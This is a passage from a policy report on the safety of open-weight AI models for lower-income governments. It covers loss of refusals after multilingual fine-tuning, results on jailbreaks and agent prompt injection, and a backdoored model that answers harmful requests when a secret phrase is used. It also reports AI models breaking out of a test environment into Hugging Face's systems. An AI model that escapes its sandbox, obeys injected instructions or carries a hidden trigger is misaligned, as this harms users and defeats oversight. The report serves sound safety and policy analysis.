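Those experiments used English data. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in nine languages, including Hindi and Portuguese (the official language of Mozambique). They fine-tuned six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on the same 1,000 harmless examples in each language. They then tested every version with 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language used to fine-tune it.

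The results varied. After training in Hindi, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 complied with 77% of harmful requests in English, up from 30%, and with 42% in Hindi, up from 17%. The smallest Qwen model became less compliant, possibly because training had damaged it in general. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 is the most worrying case for a ministry, because after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese, while its results in English generally stayed the same or improved. A team that tested it only in English would have thought it was safe. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably show which models had become less safe, so good results on a model's main task are not evidence that it is still safe.

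Hawkins and colleagues used fairly aggressive training settings. With milder settings, the Hindi-trained Gemma still rose from 30% to 45% in English. They also translated the answers back into English and relied on a program to judge them.

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) showed in *Lost in Refusal* that automatic judges can exaggerate the damage. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic filter then flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful prompts, up from 5.2% before fine-tuning, while the English share hardly changed. The rise was just as large when they left Korean out of the training data. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read some of the answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. All three also found a rise, but only about 40% to 75%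 as large as the filter's. After fine-tuning, the filter also flagged more of the model's answers to harmless questions, so part of the increase was probably a reaction to the model's new writing style.

The Swahili results show how much harder this is to measure in an African language. Tiny Aya's refusal rate for harmful prompts in Swahili fell by 9.3 percentage points after the training, which included no Swahili, but the share of answers that the filter flagged stayed about the same. The additional answers may have been harmless or useless, or the filter may have missed the harmful ones. The filter was too inaccurate in Swahili to tell, and nobody on the team could read the language. Neither study fine-tuned a model in an African language.

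Evidence on finished national models is also limited. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two models built by further training Llama 3 8B, one for Thai and one for the Nordic languages. Prompts designed to get around refusals worked in 15.6% of attempts on the original model, and two to three times as often on the adapted ones. Native speakers rated the Thai model's writing as more fluent than the original's, though it did slightly worse on a Thai exam. The safety test used only ten harmful requests, each disguised in 75 ways, and it doesn't show which stage of the adaptation caused the difference. Thailand and the Nordic countries are not lower-income states, but Nigeria's ministry also started from Llama 3 8B, so its model's safeguards could have weakened in a similar way.

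### The language gap before fine-tuning

Developers do most of their safety training in English, and Chinese developers also in Chinese. The refusals that models learn this way carry over only partly to other languages. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that safety training cuts harmful answers by about 45% in languages with plenty of training text, but by only about 20% in languages with little.

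In 2025, government AI safety bodies from nine members of an international network, including Singapore, Japan and the UK, jointly tested how well safeguards work in languages other than English. Kenya was the only lower-income state among them. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that the safeguards worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English level. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. In some languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. Both people and a language model judged the answers, but the testers ran the prompts only once in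 most languages and had few reviewers per language.

Other tests have found much larger gaps. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o Mini, a closed model, refused harmful requests 46 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English. Harmful help may not have risen by as much, because a model that misunderstands a Yoruba request and writes something irrelevant has neither refused nor helped. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across ten African languages, where models often failed to help with unsafe requests only because their command of the language was too poor.

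A model with poor Yoruba can look safer than it is, because it misunderstands harmful requests or can't answer them usefully. Fine-tuning that improves its Yoruba may remove this accidental protection, even if its refusals stay as strong as before. Poor Yoruba is not a good safeguard, because it also makes the model useless to honest users. Better language skills don't have to make a model more dangerous. Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and still resisted most attacks in all three.

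The choice of base model makes a large difference to safety. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models with 6,000 prompts written for South Asian cultures, in 12 languages of the region. Overall, 18.7% of the answers were unsafe, but the share was 49.5% for Alibaba's Qwen and 45.5% for a model from the French company Mistral. For the closed GPT-4o, it was 20.7%. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 was among the best, with 79% of its answers rated safe. An Indian ministry could therefore get better protection from one open-weight model than from another, before adding any safeguards of its own.

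### American tests of DeepSeek's safeguards

Many African developers have turned to Chinese base models, so those models' safeguards matter. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of them answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

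CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as reading and sending email. Attackers can hide instructions for an agent in a web page or message. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. For a ministry, this may be more serious than weak refusals, because an outsider could use the ministry's own agent to steal its files. The risk is very small if the ministry only uses a model to translate leaflets and gives it no access to email or files.

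The testers used downloaded DeepSeek weights, not the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results apply to a ministry that hosts the model itself. They don't show that open weights as such are the problem, because gpt-oss, one of the American models in the evaluation, is also open-weight.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. But anyone can download the same DeepSeek weights and repeat the tests. The age of the tests is a better reason for caution, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have released new models since. A ministry should test the model it plans to use.

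### Which harms need a capable model

Unsafe medical advice comes mostly from mistakes rather than intent to harm. For example, a small model with poor Yoruba may give a mother the wrong dose for her child. The risk of such mistakes is greatest with the small models that most states can afford to host. Refusal tests don't detect them because they use requests that a model should refuse. Adding more refusals could make a health service worse if the model began to reject ordinary questions about medicines. The remedy is to have clinicians check the model's answers in the local language.

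Fraud, harassment and incitement also need only a small model. A model fine-tuned in Hausa can write the fluent, convincing messages a scammer needs. The victims will mostly be Hausa speakers, so a foreign developer has less reason to look for the problem than Nigeria's government does. Accidental loss of safeguards matters here because it may affect some subjects more than others. Qi and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, both models they tested became more compliant on fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning than on most other subjects. A public chatbot with weakened refusals could give scammers free help. But restricting open-weight models would not stop scammers from using a closed model that seldom refuses in Yoruba.

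The most serious cyber and biological misuse crosses borders and depends much more on the model's capability. Almost any model can write a phishing email or simple malware. Finding unknown flaws in widely used software, or guiding someone through the difficult stages of making a biological weapon, takes far more knowledge and reasoning than an 8-billion-parameter model is likely to have. Even Kimi K3 lagged well behind the leading closed models when British and American officials tested its cyber capabilities.

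This division will change because smaller models gain the abilities of larger ones over time. Governments that treat small models as harmless today should therefore reassess them with each new generation.

### What a small team can do

The five remedies that come up most often differ in who can apply them, and only some work against a person who wants to remove the safeguards.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Against accidental loss | Against deliberate removal |
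|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in the training data | The local team | Restores many refusals | No protection |
| Filters on questions and answers | Whoever runs the service | Works if the filter knows the language | Works only on that service |
| Retesting after fine-tuning | The local team | Finds the loss so that the team can repair it | No protection |
| Filtering the pre-training data | The original developer | Protects the topics removed | The best evidence so far, for some topics |
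| Tamper-resistant training | The original developer | Uncertain | Weak so far |

**Safety examples.** A team can add harmful requests, paired with suitable refusals, to its local training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies each of 47 refusals that Tiny Aya had written before fine-tuning. In the two runs they compared, the filter then flagged 6.2% of Korean answers to harmful prompts, instead of 15.5% and 18.9% without the refusals. The rate before fine-tuning was 5.2%. The model also refused about 15% of harmless English questions that sounded dangerous, up from 9.6%. The refusals came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, and nobody read the repaired model's answers, so the improvement may be smaller in practice.

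Adding more safety examples can reduce harmful answers further, but only up to a point. *SafeMERGE* (2025) added safety examples while training Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about medical research. Increasing them from 100 to 1,000 lowered the model's score on one test of harmful answers from 18.9 to 12.5, while its accuracy on the medical questions stayed at about 78%. Qi and colleagues had less success with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 250 safety examples to a harmless dataset cut the rate of seriously harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 did no better.

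A small team can do all this. Nikkumbh and colleagues ran their main experiments on one Apple laptop, where each fine-tuning run took about 80 minutes and the extra refusals added only a few minutes. Their other runs used about $40 of rented computing. Most African developers have no better equipment. In a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi, cited by Brookings, only 1% had GPUs on site and 4% paid for them in the cloud. The rest used ordinary laptops or free online tools. Suitable examples in local languages used to be scarce, but Azime and colleagues have now published about 950 training prompts each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, with appropriate answers.

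A filter runs outside the model, so it still works after fine-tuning has weakened the model's own refusals. A filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 2 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so it can share an accelerator with a small model.

It is hard to find a safety filter that works in users' language. Azime and colleagues tested how well existing filters separate safe from unsafe prompts in ten African languages. Nearly half of the filters scored 53% or less on a measure that combines missed unsafe prompts and false alarms. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since about half of the prompts were unsafe. General-purpose models did better, but running one on every message costs more, and using a closed one would mean sending the messages abroad.

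The same researchers then trained filters on their own data that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. Native speakers had labelled the prompts, many of which concern local matters that foreign filters may not cover, such as ethnic tension and political grievances. The data covered ten languages, including Oromo, Twi and Wolof, but not Chichewa, so a Malawian team would have to collect its own examples or first translate its messages into English, which would lose some meaning.

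Testing after fine-tuning is the cheapest remedy and would show whether the others are needed. Awarri's model card reports no such safety test, but the *AfriGuard* data now include about 1,000 test prompts each for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. At 500 tokens an answer, the Nigerian model would generate about 1.5 million tokens, which would take less than half an hour on the $1-an-hour accelerator assumed in the earlier cost estimates. A native speaker spending two minutes on each answer would then need ten hours to check a sample of 300.

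Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend testing in every language the service will offer, including those not in the training data. They also advise running the automatic filter on harmless questions to see whether the fine-tuned model's style makes it flag more answers. A native speaker should also read some answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* adds that testers should record whether the model understood the request. A team also has to check that its repairs haven't damaged the model in other ways. *IndoSafety* (2025), for example, tested general knowledge and culture after safety training for Indonesian languages.

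Retesting can miss deliberate tampering. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave seriously harmful answers to only 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the request contained a secret phrase. A ministry that downloads a Swahili model from an unknown developer could therefore test it and wrongly conclude that it is safe. The ministry would be safer fine-tuning a known developer's model itself, even if the result is worse at Swahili.

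### What only the original developer can do

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals much more easily than it can add knowledge the model never had, so filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data could provide a more durable safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data without text that could help with biological threats. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them this material through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after pre-training. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

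The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user or a search tool supplied it. Filtering also suits biological threats better than fraud, because dangerous biology is a specialised subject, while scam messages use ordinary language. The experiment used models with 6.9 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that filtering would work in a larger model like Kimi K3, which might work out some of the missing knowledge from the rest of its training.

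A ministry can choose a model whose developer filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data, which the ministry can't do itself for a model it downloads. OpenAI reports that it filtered hazardous biological material from the data for its gpt-oss models, the smaller of which runs on a single accelerator. Choosing a filtered model costs the ministry nothing extra if the model is good enough in its languages. A health ministry should still check that the model answers ordinary questions about infectious diseases well.

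Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a model's safeguards in place even when someone later trains the model to drop them. It would be very useful for open weights if it worked, but Gomes cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that people can remove such protections within minutes, using a few dozen training examples. The method also has to block harmful training without blocking legitimate changes, such as fine-tuning in Hausa. If a developer made its weights too hard to change, lower-income states would lose one of the main reasons for downloading them.

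No current remedy reliably prevents the deliberate removal of safeguards across all kinds of harm. Filtering pre-training data offers some protection against biological misuse, and a ministry can keep its own service safe for honest users, but neither measure will stop someone from using a small model on a laptop to commit fraud.

### When local fine-tuning makes a model safer

Local teams can also use fine-tuning to add protection that the original developer left out. Azime and colleagues found that training models on safe and unsafe prompts in African languages substantially improved their handling of both. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports similar results for many languages at once. Researchers trained Apertus, the Swiss public model, and the American OLMo on refusals mixed with harmless answers, and attacks in those languages succeeded much less often. Apertus became only slightly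 more likely to refuse harmless requests, but OLMo became much more likely to do so. The training also reduced the models' ability in maths somewhat.

A team in Lagos or Kampala is also more likely than a foreign company to recognize a local scam or ethnic slur. Brookings suggests that African researchers build this testing expertise and offer it to developers in exchange for better access to their models. With open weights, researchers can start before reaching such an agreement, because they don't need the developer's permission to test, repair and republish a model.

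They can also correct political restrictions that a foreign developer has built in. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects censored in China, and reported that the model was still as good at maths and reasoning. A government that wanted to use a Chinese model in history lessons could do the same, or use a version that someone else has already corrected.

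Such training carries the same risk as any other fine-tuning, because a model that learns to stop refusing political questions may also refuse fewer dangerous ones, so the team would have to test its answers to both kinds. Governments can also use the method to restrict political answers, for instance by training a national model to avoid criticizing the president. Citizens could check for this more easily if the ministry published its training data and test results along with the weights.

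## Proposals to restrict open releases and the evidence behind them

Local repairs can't prevent deliberate misuse, so some politicians and researchers want governments to act before a developer publishes a model's weights, or even before it trains the model. Most of their proposals would not stop anyone from publishing weights, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

### Where the proposals would intervene

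| Point of control | Example | Who backs it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Chinese draft export controls on the largest models | China's commerce ministry | Draft, with registration of some transfers already required |
| Testing or delay before release | US executive order of 2 June 2026 | President Trump | In force but voluntary, and not applied to open models |
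| Hosting and distribution | Liability for American companies that host Chinese models | Some White House officials | Considered and dropped in 2025 |
| Purchase and business use | Bill to ban imports of Chinese AI | Senator Josh Hawley | Introduced in January 2025, not passed |
| Chips and remote computing | US rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies | The Treasury and the National Security Council | In force since 19 November 2026 |
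| Distillation | Sanctions on companies that copy American models | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Threatened |

China's draft is the closest that either of the two leading countries has come to requiring a permit to publish weights. The best-known American attempt to regulate such releases was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from many modified copies. Critics objected that nobody who publishes weights can take responsibility for what strangers do with them, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

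A testing rule would delay the decision to publish a model until its capabilities had been measured. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of openness based on a risk assessment.

Rules on hosting would leave the weights public but make them harder to use. In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers over domestic supply chains. Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation stopped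 both plans.

Hawley's bill would have banned the import of AI technology developed in China. Just Security, a law and policy journal, lists other measures that American officials have suggested, including emergency powers over commercial transactions, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, disclosure requirements and warning letters from financial regulators.

Officials have also discussed adding Chinese developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Stan (2026) explains in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that American suppliers need a licence to sell to a listed company. Downloading a model such as Qwen involves no sale to Alibaba, so a listing seems poorly suited to stopping Americans from using Chinese models. Axios nevertheless reports that a listing would effectively cut off American access, perhaps because companies would rather drop a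 model than dispute how the law applies.

### The EU's two compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already has separate rules for open models. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as "general-purpose" if training it took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

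The earlier rule of thumb estimates training compute as six calculations per active parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 × 10²³ calculations, so the model counts as general-purpose but is far below the higher threshold. Kimi K3, with about 104 billion active parameters, would pass 10²⁵ calculations after about 16 trillion tokens, less than half of what Alibaba used for Qwen3.

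Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model, and do not charge for it. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that cap the number of users, so Nigeria's model, which is limited to 1,000 users, would not qualify for the exemption if the ministry offered it in Europe. Kimi K3 probably would not qualify either, because Moonshot wants a share of hosts' revenue.

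The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply to both open and closed models, and none forbids publishing the weights. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model from the market, but this has little effect once people have downloaded the weights, so European officials would have to use their influence before the release.

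### The case for restriction

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, stop people from removing the safeguards or monitor how they use the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that openly releasing a model with dangerous capabilities therefore creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI also recognises the benefits of open weights.

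The institute treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. It tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks. The model did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and on the networks it matched a closed model from just under seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. A hospital that needs a year to replace its old software would not finish within any of these lags.

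Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied after a few repeated requests. The open models were also cheaper to use. One long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

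Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

The exploit tasks came from ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

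The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave the model a foothold in the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
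| Tasks that reached arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Completed network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 trails the closed models most on the most dangerous skill, turning browser vulnerabilities into full control of a machine. It made some progress but never succeeded, while the best closed models did so about half the time. Its single completed network attack is more worrying. The testers concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. Only four closed models had done this before. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying, even on a hosted service.

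An attacker can also try again. At a one-in-ten success rate, ten attempts would produce one success on average and cost a few hundred dollars at prices like those for GLM-5.2. But that rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten attempts, and one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 1% to 45%.

UK AISI and CAISI describe the assessment as preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a small set of tests, and they based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route through it, so a well-run bank would be much harder to break into. They also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure maximum ability. A criminal with an ordinary account would get less from those models than the table suggests, whereas anyone with Kimi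 K3's weights can run it without outside filters. The gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models may therefore be smaller for an ordinary criminal than it was in the tests.

### What Kimi K3 adds to existing risks

Opponents of restriction reply that the right measure is marginal risk rather than a model's abilities. Marginal risk is the harm an open release adds to what people can already do with closed models, older open models, search engines and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the standard version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Under their framework, researchers name a specific threat, then establish how large the risk is and how good the defences are without open models. They then show what risk open models add, judge how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed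 existing studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

The argument does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce. They judged it low, at the time, for finding software vulnerabilities automatically.

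How much Kimi K3 added depends on the baseline. Compared with GLM-5.2, which was already public and could not be recalled, it made a modest addition of about six steps on the simulated network and eight points on ExploitBench. Compared with the open models of early 2025, it would look like a much bigger change. If governments judge every release only against the previous one, they may approve a series of modest additions that together amount to a large one. Kapoor and colleagues' framework is therefore useful here only if whoever applies it states the baseline and keeps it the same across releases.

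The risks of open models should also be compared with those of closed models, which people misuse too. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into spying on about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Restricting open weights would not have prevented this. But Anthropic detected the campaign because the requests went through its servers, and no developer could have noticed the same group using a downloaded model.

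Defenders use open models too. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested with reduced safeguards broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A full account of marginal risk has to subtract benefits like this, but how often they occur is unknown. Closed developers could also reduce the need for open models by giving vetted defenders fewer restrictions.

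In cybersecurity, Kimi K3 probably added little to the abilities of skilled attackers and somewhat more to those of unskilled ones. The next large open models could add much more. AISI saw exceptional jumps in two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. Kimi K3, released three months later, did not make one.

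### The biology trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, the best direct evidence on marginal risk comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code.

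Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help).

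The trial is good evidence against the claim that the AI of mid-2025 could turn a novice into a competent virologist. But so few people in either group finished that it does not rule out AI having given some help. It also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who are more likely to succeed in the first place.

The trial also can't show what newer models do. If the best open models trail closed ones by about four months, the open models available in autumn 2026 match the closed models of that spring, which came out most of a year after the models in the trial. Repeating the experiment with Kimi K3 would help, but it would be slow. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their participants had finished, and by then developers had replaced the models tested. A government that waited for a human trial before restricting any model would always be judging an earlier generation.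 Written tests of biological knowledge are much faster but reveal less about whether someone can keep cells alive in a dish.

The possible harm also differs between fields. Software companies can fix a vulnerability within days and distribute the fix worldwide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. The same marginal risk therefore justifies more caution in biology than in cybersecurity. This difference also favours measures aimed at biology, such as filtering pre-training data, over a limit on all models above a certain size.

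### From the executive order to Kimi K3

American policy on open weights changed direction several times between June and November 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The National Security Agency was to decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for publishing a model.

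Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the summer's first restriction, a licence requirement on two closed models from Anthropic. On 17 June, Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2025. According to Stan's account of that report, the administration had held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

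In mid-July, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) quoted a senior administration official as saying there was "plenty of ongoing work" beyond the order. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios reported that officials were reviving the restrictions they had dropped the year before. By then, some officials who had opposed these measures had left the White House. David Sacks, an outside adviser on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

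Within days the White House settled on a narrower complaint. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale, that is, training its own model on Fable's answers. He called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but large-scale covert copying unacceptable. Bessent wrote that in such cases "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that the distinction would let the government punish Chinese companies without restricting open models in general. The charge is about property rather than safety. Proving that Moonshot copied Fable would not show that Kimi K3 helps anyone build a weapon, and a model can be dangerous without being copied.

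Distillation may not explain much of Kimi K3's performance either. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that it did, and Uren cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying developers now rely less on distillation. If they are right, stopping it would slow Chinese developers less than the White House hopes.

### The industry letter, Anthropic and OpenAI

On 24 July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted an open letter against restrictions. It started with 25 signatories, and James (2026) noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic, appear on the much longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

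The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to pay for shared computing and data and to avoid "premature restrictions". They do not mention China, although the threat to Chinese models prompted the letter.

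Most of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*), and companies such as Replit build their products on cheap models from others. Their financial interest doesn't make their argument wrong. The Hugging Face case supports the point about defenders, but the claim that openness makes models safer has weaker support because people can easily remove safeguards.

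Amodei replied on 27 July, in a post published by Anthropic, that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely" to him.

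Amodei's objection applies equally to Hawley's bill, the hosting proposal and a ban on government use. These measures might protect officials from hidden flaws in a foreign model, or American companies from competition, but a criminal abroad could still use the same weights. Mandatory testing fits the evidence better because it would apply to the most capable models and produce the measurements needed for the argument about marginal risk, but a Chinese developer could ignore an American requirement. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Controls on chips and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in two of its three proposals.

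OpenAI's position is less clear. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" and that OpenAI believed in access, but he did not directly oppose a ban. The company signed the letter soon afterwards. Ball, by contrast, had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", in remarks quoted by Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). He meant that they discourage investment in leading models, and he warned that if they came to dominate, the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure. A government in Malawi or Senegal may want that outcome.

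The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. This lobbying conflicts with OpenAI's signature, but it would conflict with Amodei's post only if the limits went beyond the measures he publicly supports. According to the same report, the White House was leaning towards bans on particular models instead of a general ban.

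### The testing framework and the November chip rule

Officials previewed the testing framework to AI companies on 4 August, but the administration did not publish the text. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework applies to closed models that developers submit voluntarily, and it states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they might extend it to open models later.

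The exemption covers the models for which testing before release matters most, because their developers can't fix anything afterwards. Its defenders argue that a voluntary American scheme was never going to bind Moonshot or Alibaba. But testing is possible without a developer's full cooperation. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before it published the weights, and the British and American testers evaluated it in that period. They had about a week and could not have delayed the release, whatever they found.

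The government's next binding step was a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 15 November and which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) noted, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chinese companies cannot legally buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres abroad. Anyone who supplies such chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Existing data centres that do this have 90 days to obtain a licence. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because officials consider smuggling from those countries a particular risk.

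The same rule removed the Biden administration's export control on the weights of closed models. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control, but the text stayed in the regulations until this rule removed it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The House of Representatives has passed a wider bill on remote access, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

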